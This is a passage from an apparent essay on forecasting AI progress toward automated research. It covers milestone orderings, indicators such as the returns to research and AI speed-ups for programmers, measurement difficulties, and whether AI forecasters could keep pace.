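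### Orderings, short horizons and indicators

Some useful forecasts don't need a date. Christiano's test is whether world output will double over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period, and it applies whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2047. Predicting the order of milestones also helps with planning. For example, if automated coding is likely to come well before automated research taste, a company can prepare its next safety measures when automated coding arrives, without guessing the year.

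Forecasting over shorter periods also reduces the error from a wrong growth law, but only if forecasters update quickly enough. The AI Futures Project aims to update every quarter, and in 2026 one quarter was long enough to overturn its forecasts. If research ran at ten times today's pace, a quarter's worth of today's progress would happen in about nine days, so forecasters would have to update that often to keep up as well as they do now.

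The most useful indicators are those that determine the growth law, including the returns to research, the time each round of improvement takes, and the share of research that AI does. Companies publish little about the first two. For instance, Anthropic withheld METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and key figures on research inputs, which outsiders would need to calculate r.

Estimates of the share of research done by AI are easier to find, but the share is harder to define. In its simple model, METR assumes that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026. Anthropic put the share that AI completed with only high-level supervision at 1% as late as March. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because people may still check and direct work that AI is able to do. But a forecaster who treated them as the same measure would wrongly conclude that automation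 had collapsed.

A better measurement of how much AI speeds up programmers could help forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was 2-fold and that the amount by which it exceeds 1 doubles every five months. He thought an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. At that rate, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

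But the current speed-up is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold gain in April, while a METR study had found gains of 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold. METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives September 2027 if the true figure in August was 4, and May 2029 if it was 1.2. A good trial inside an AI company could greatly narrow this 20-month range.

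AI progress may become harder to measure just when measuring it matters most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks are expensive to design, and human experts need more time to complete them for comparison. If tests stop at tasks of a certain length, forecasters may be unable to tell steady exponential growth from the start of an explosion.

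### Whether AI forecasters could keep pace

AI could take over much of this forecasting work. It could read every new result, rerun thousands of simulations and revise a forecast within hours. But it would need to be more accurate than human superforecasters, who Todd found had underestimated recent AI progress more than the experts did.

Speed also can't make up for missing evidence. If two growth laws' predictions differ by less than the measurement error, an AI can't tell which law is right by thinking about the data for longer. It may design a better experiment, but somebody still has to run it. An AI with access to a company's private records might forecast that company's progress much better than a cleverer system that has only public benchmarks.

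Marcus Hutter has pointed out that acceleration seen from outside may look ordinary to minds that speed up with it. In the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, for example, an outside observer sees computing speed double in two years, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. But the AI researchers run on those computers and think faster after every doubling, so each doubling takes two years for them. They experience steady exponential growth, and the next doubling is no harder for them to forecast than the last.

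This works only for things that speed up along with the forecaster. To a mind that thinks ten times as fast as a person, a three-month training run would seem to take two and a half years, and a chip factory that takes three years to build would seem to take thirty. To such a forecaster, the parts of the loop that depend on the physical world would appear to slow down, and stagnation might be more of a worry than an explosion.

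AI forecasters might be able to warn people what the next month of research was likely to bring, but a government that needed a year to pass a law would still have to write it for systems that would take ten years to develop at today's pace.
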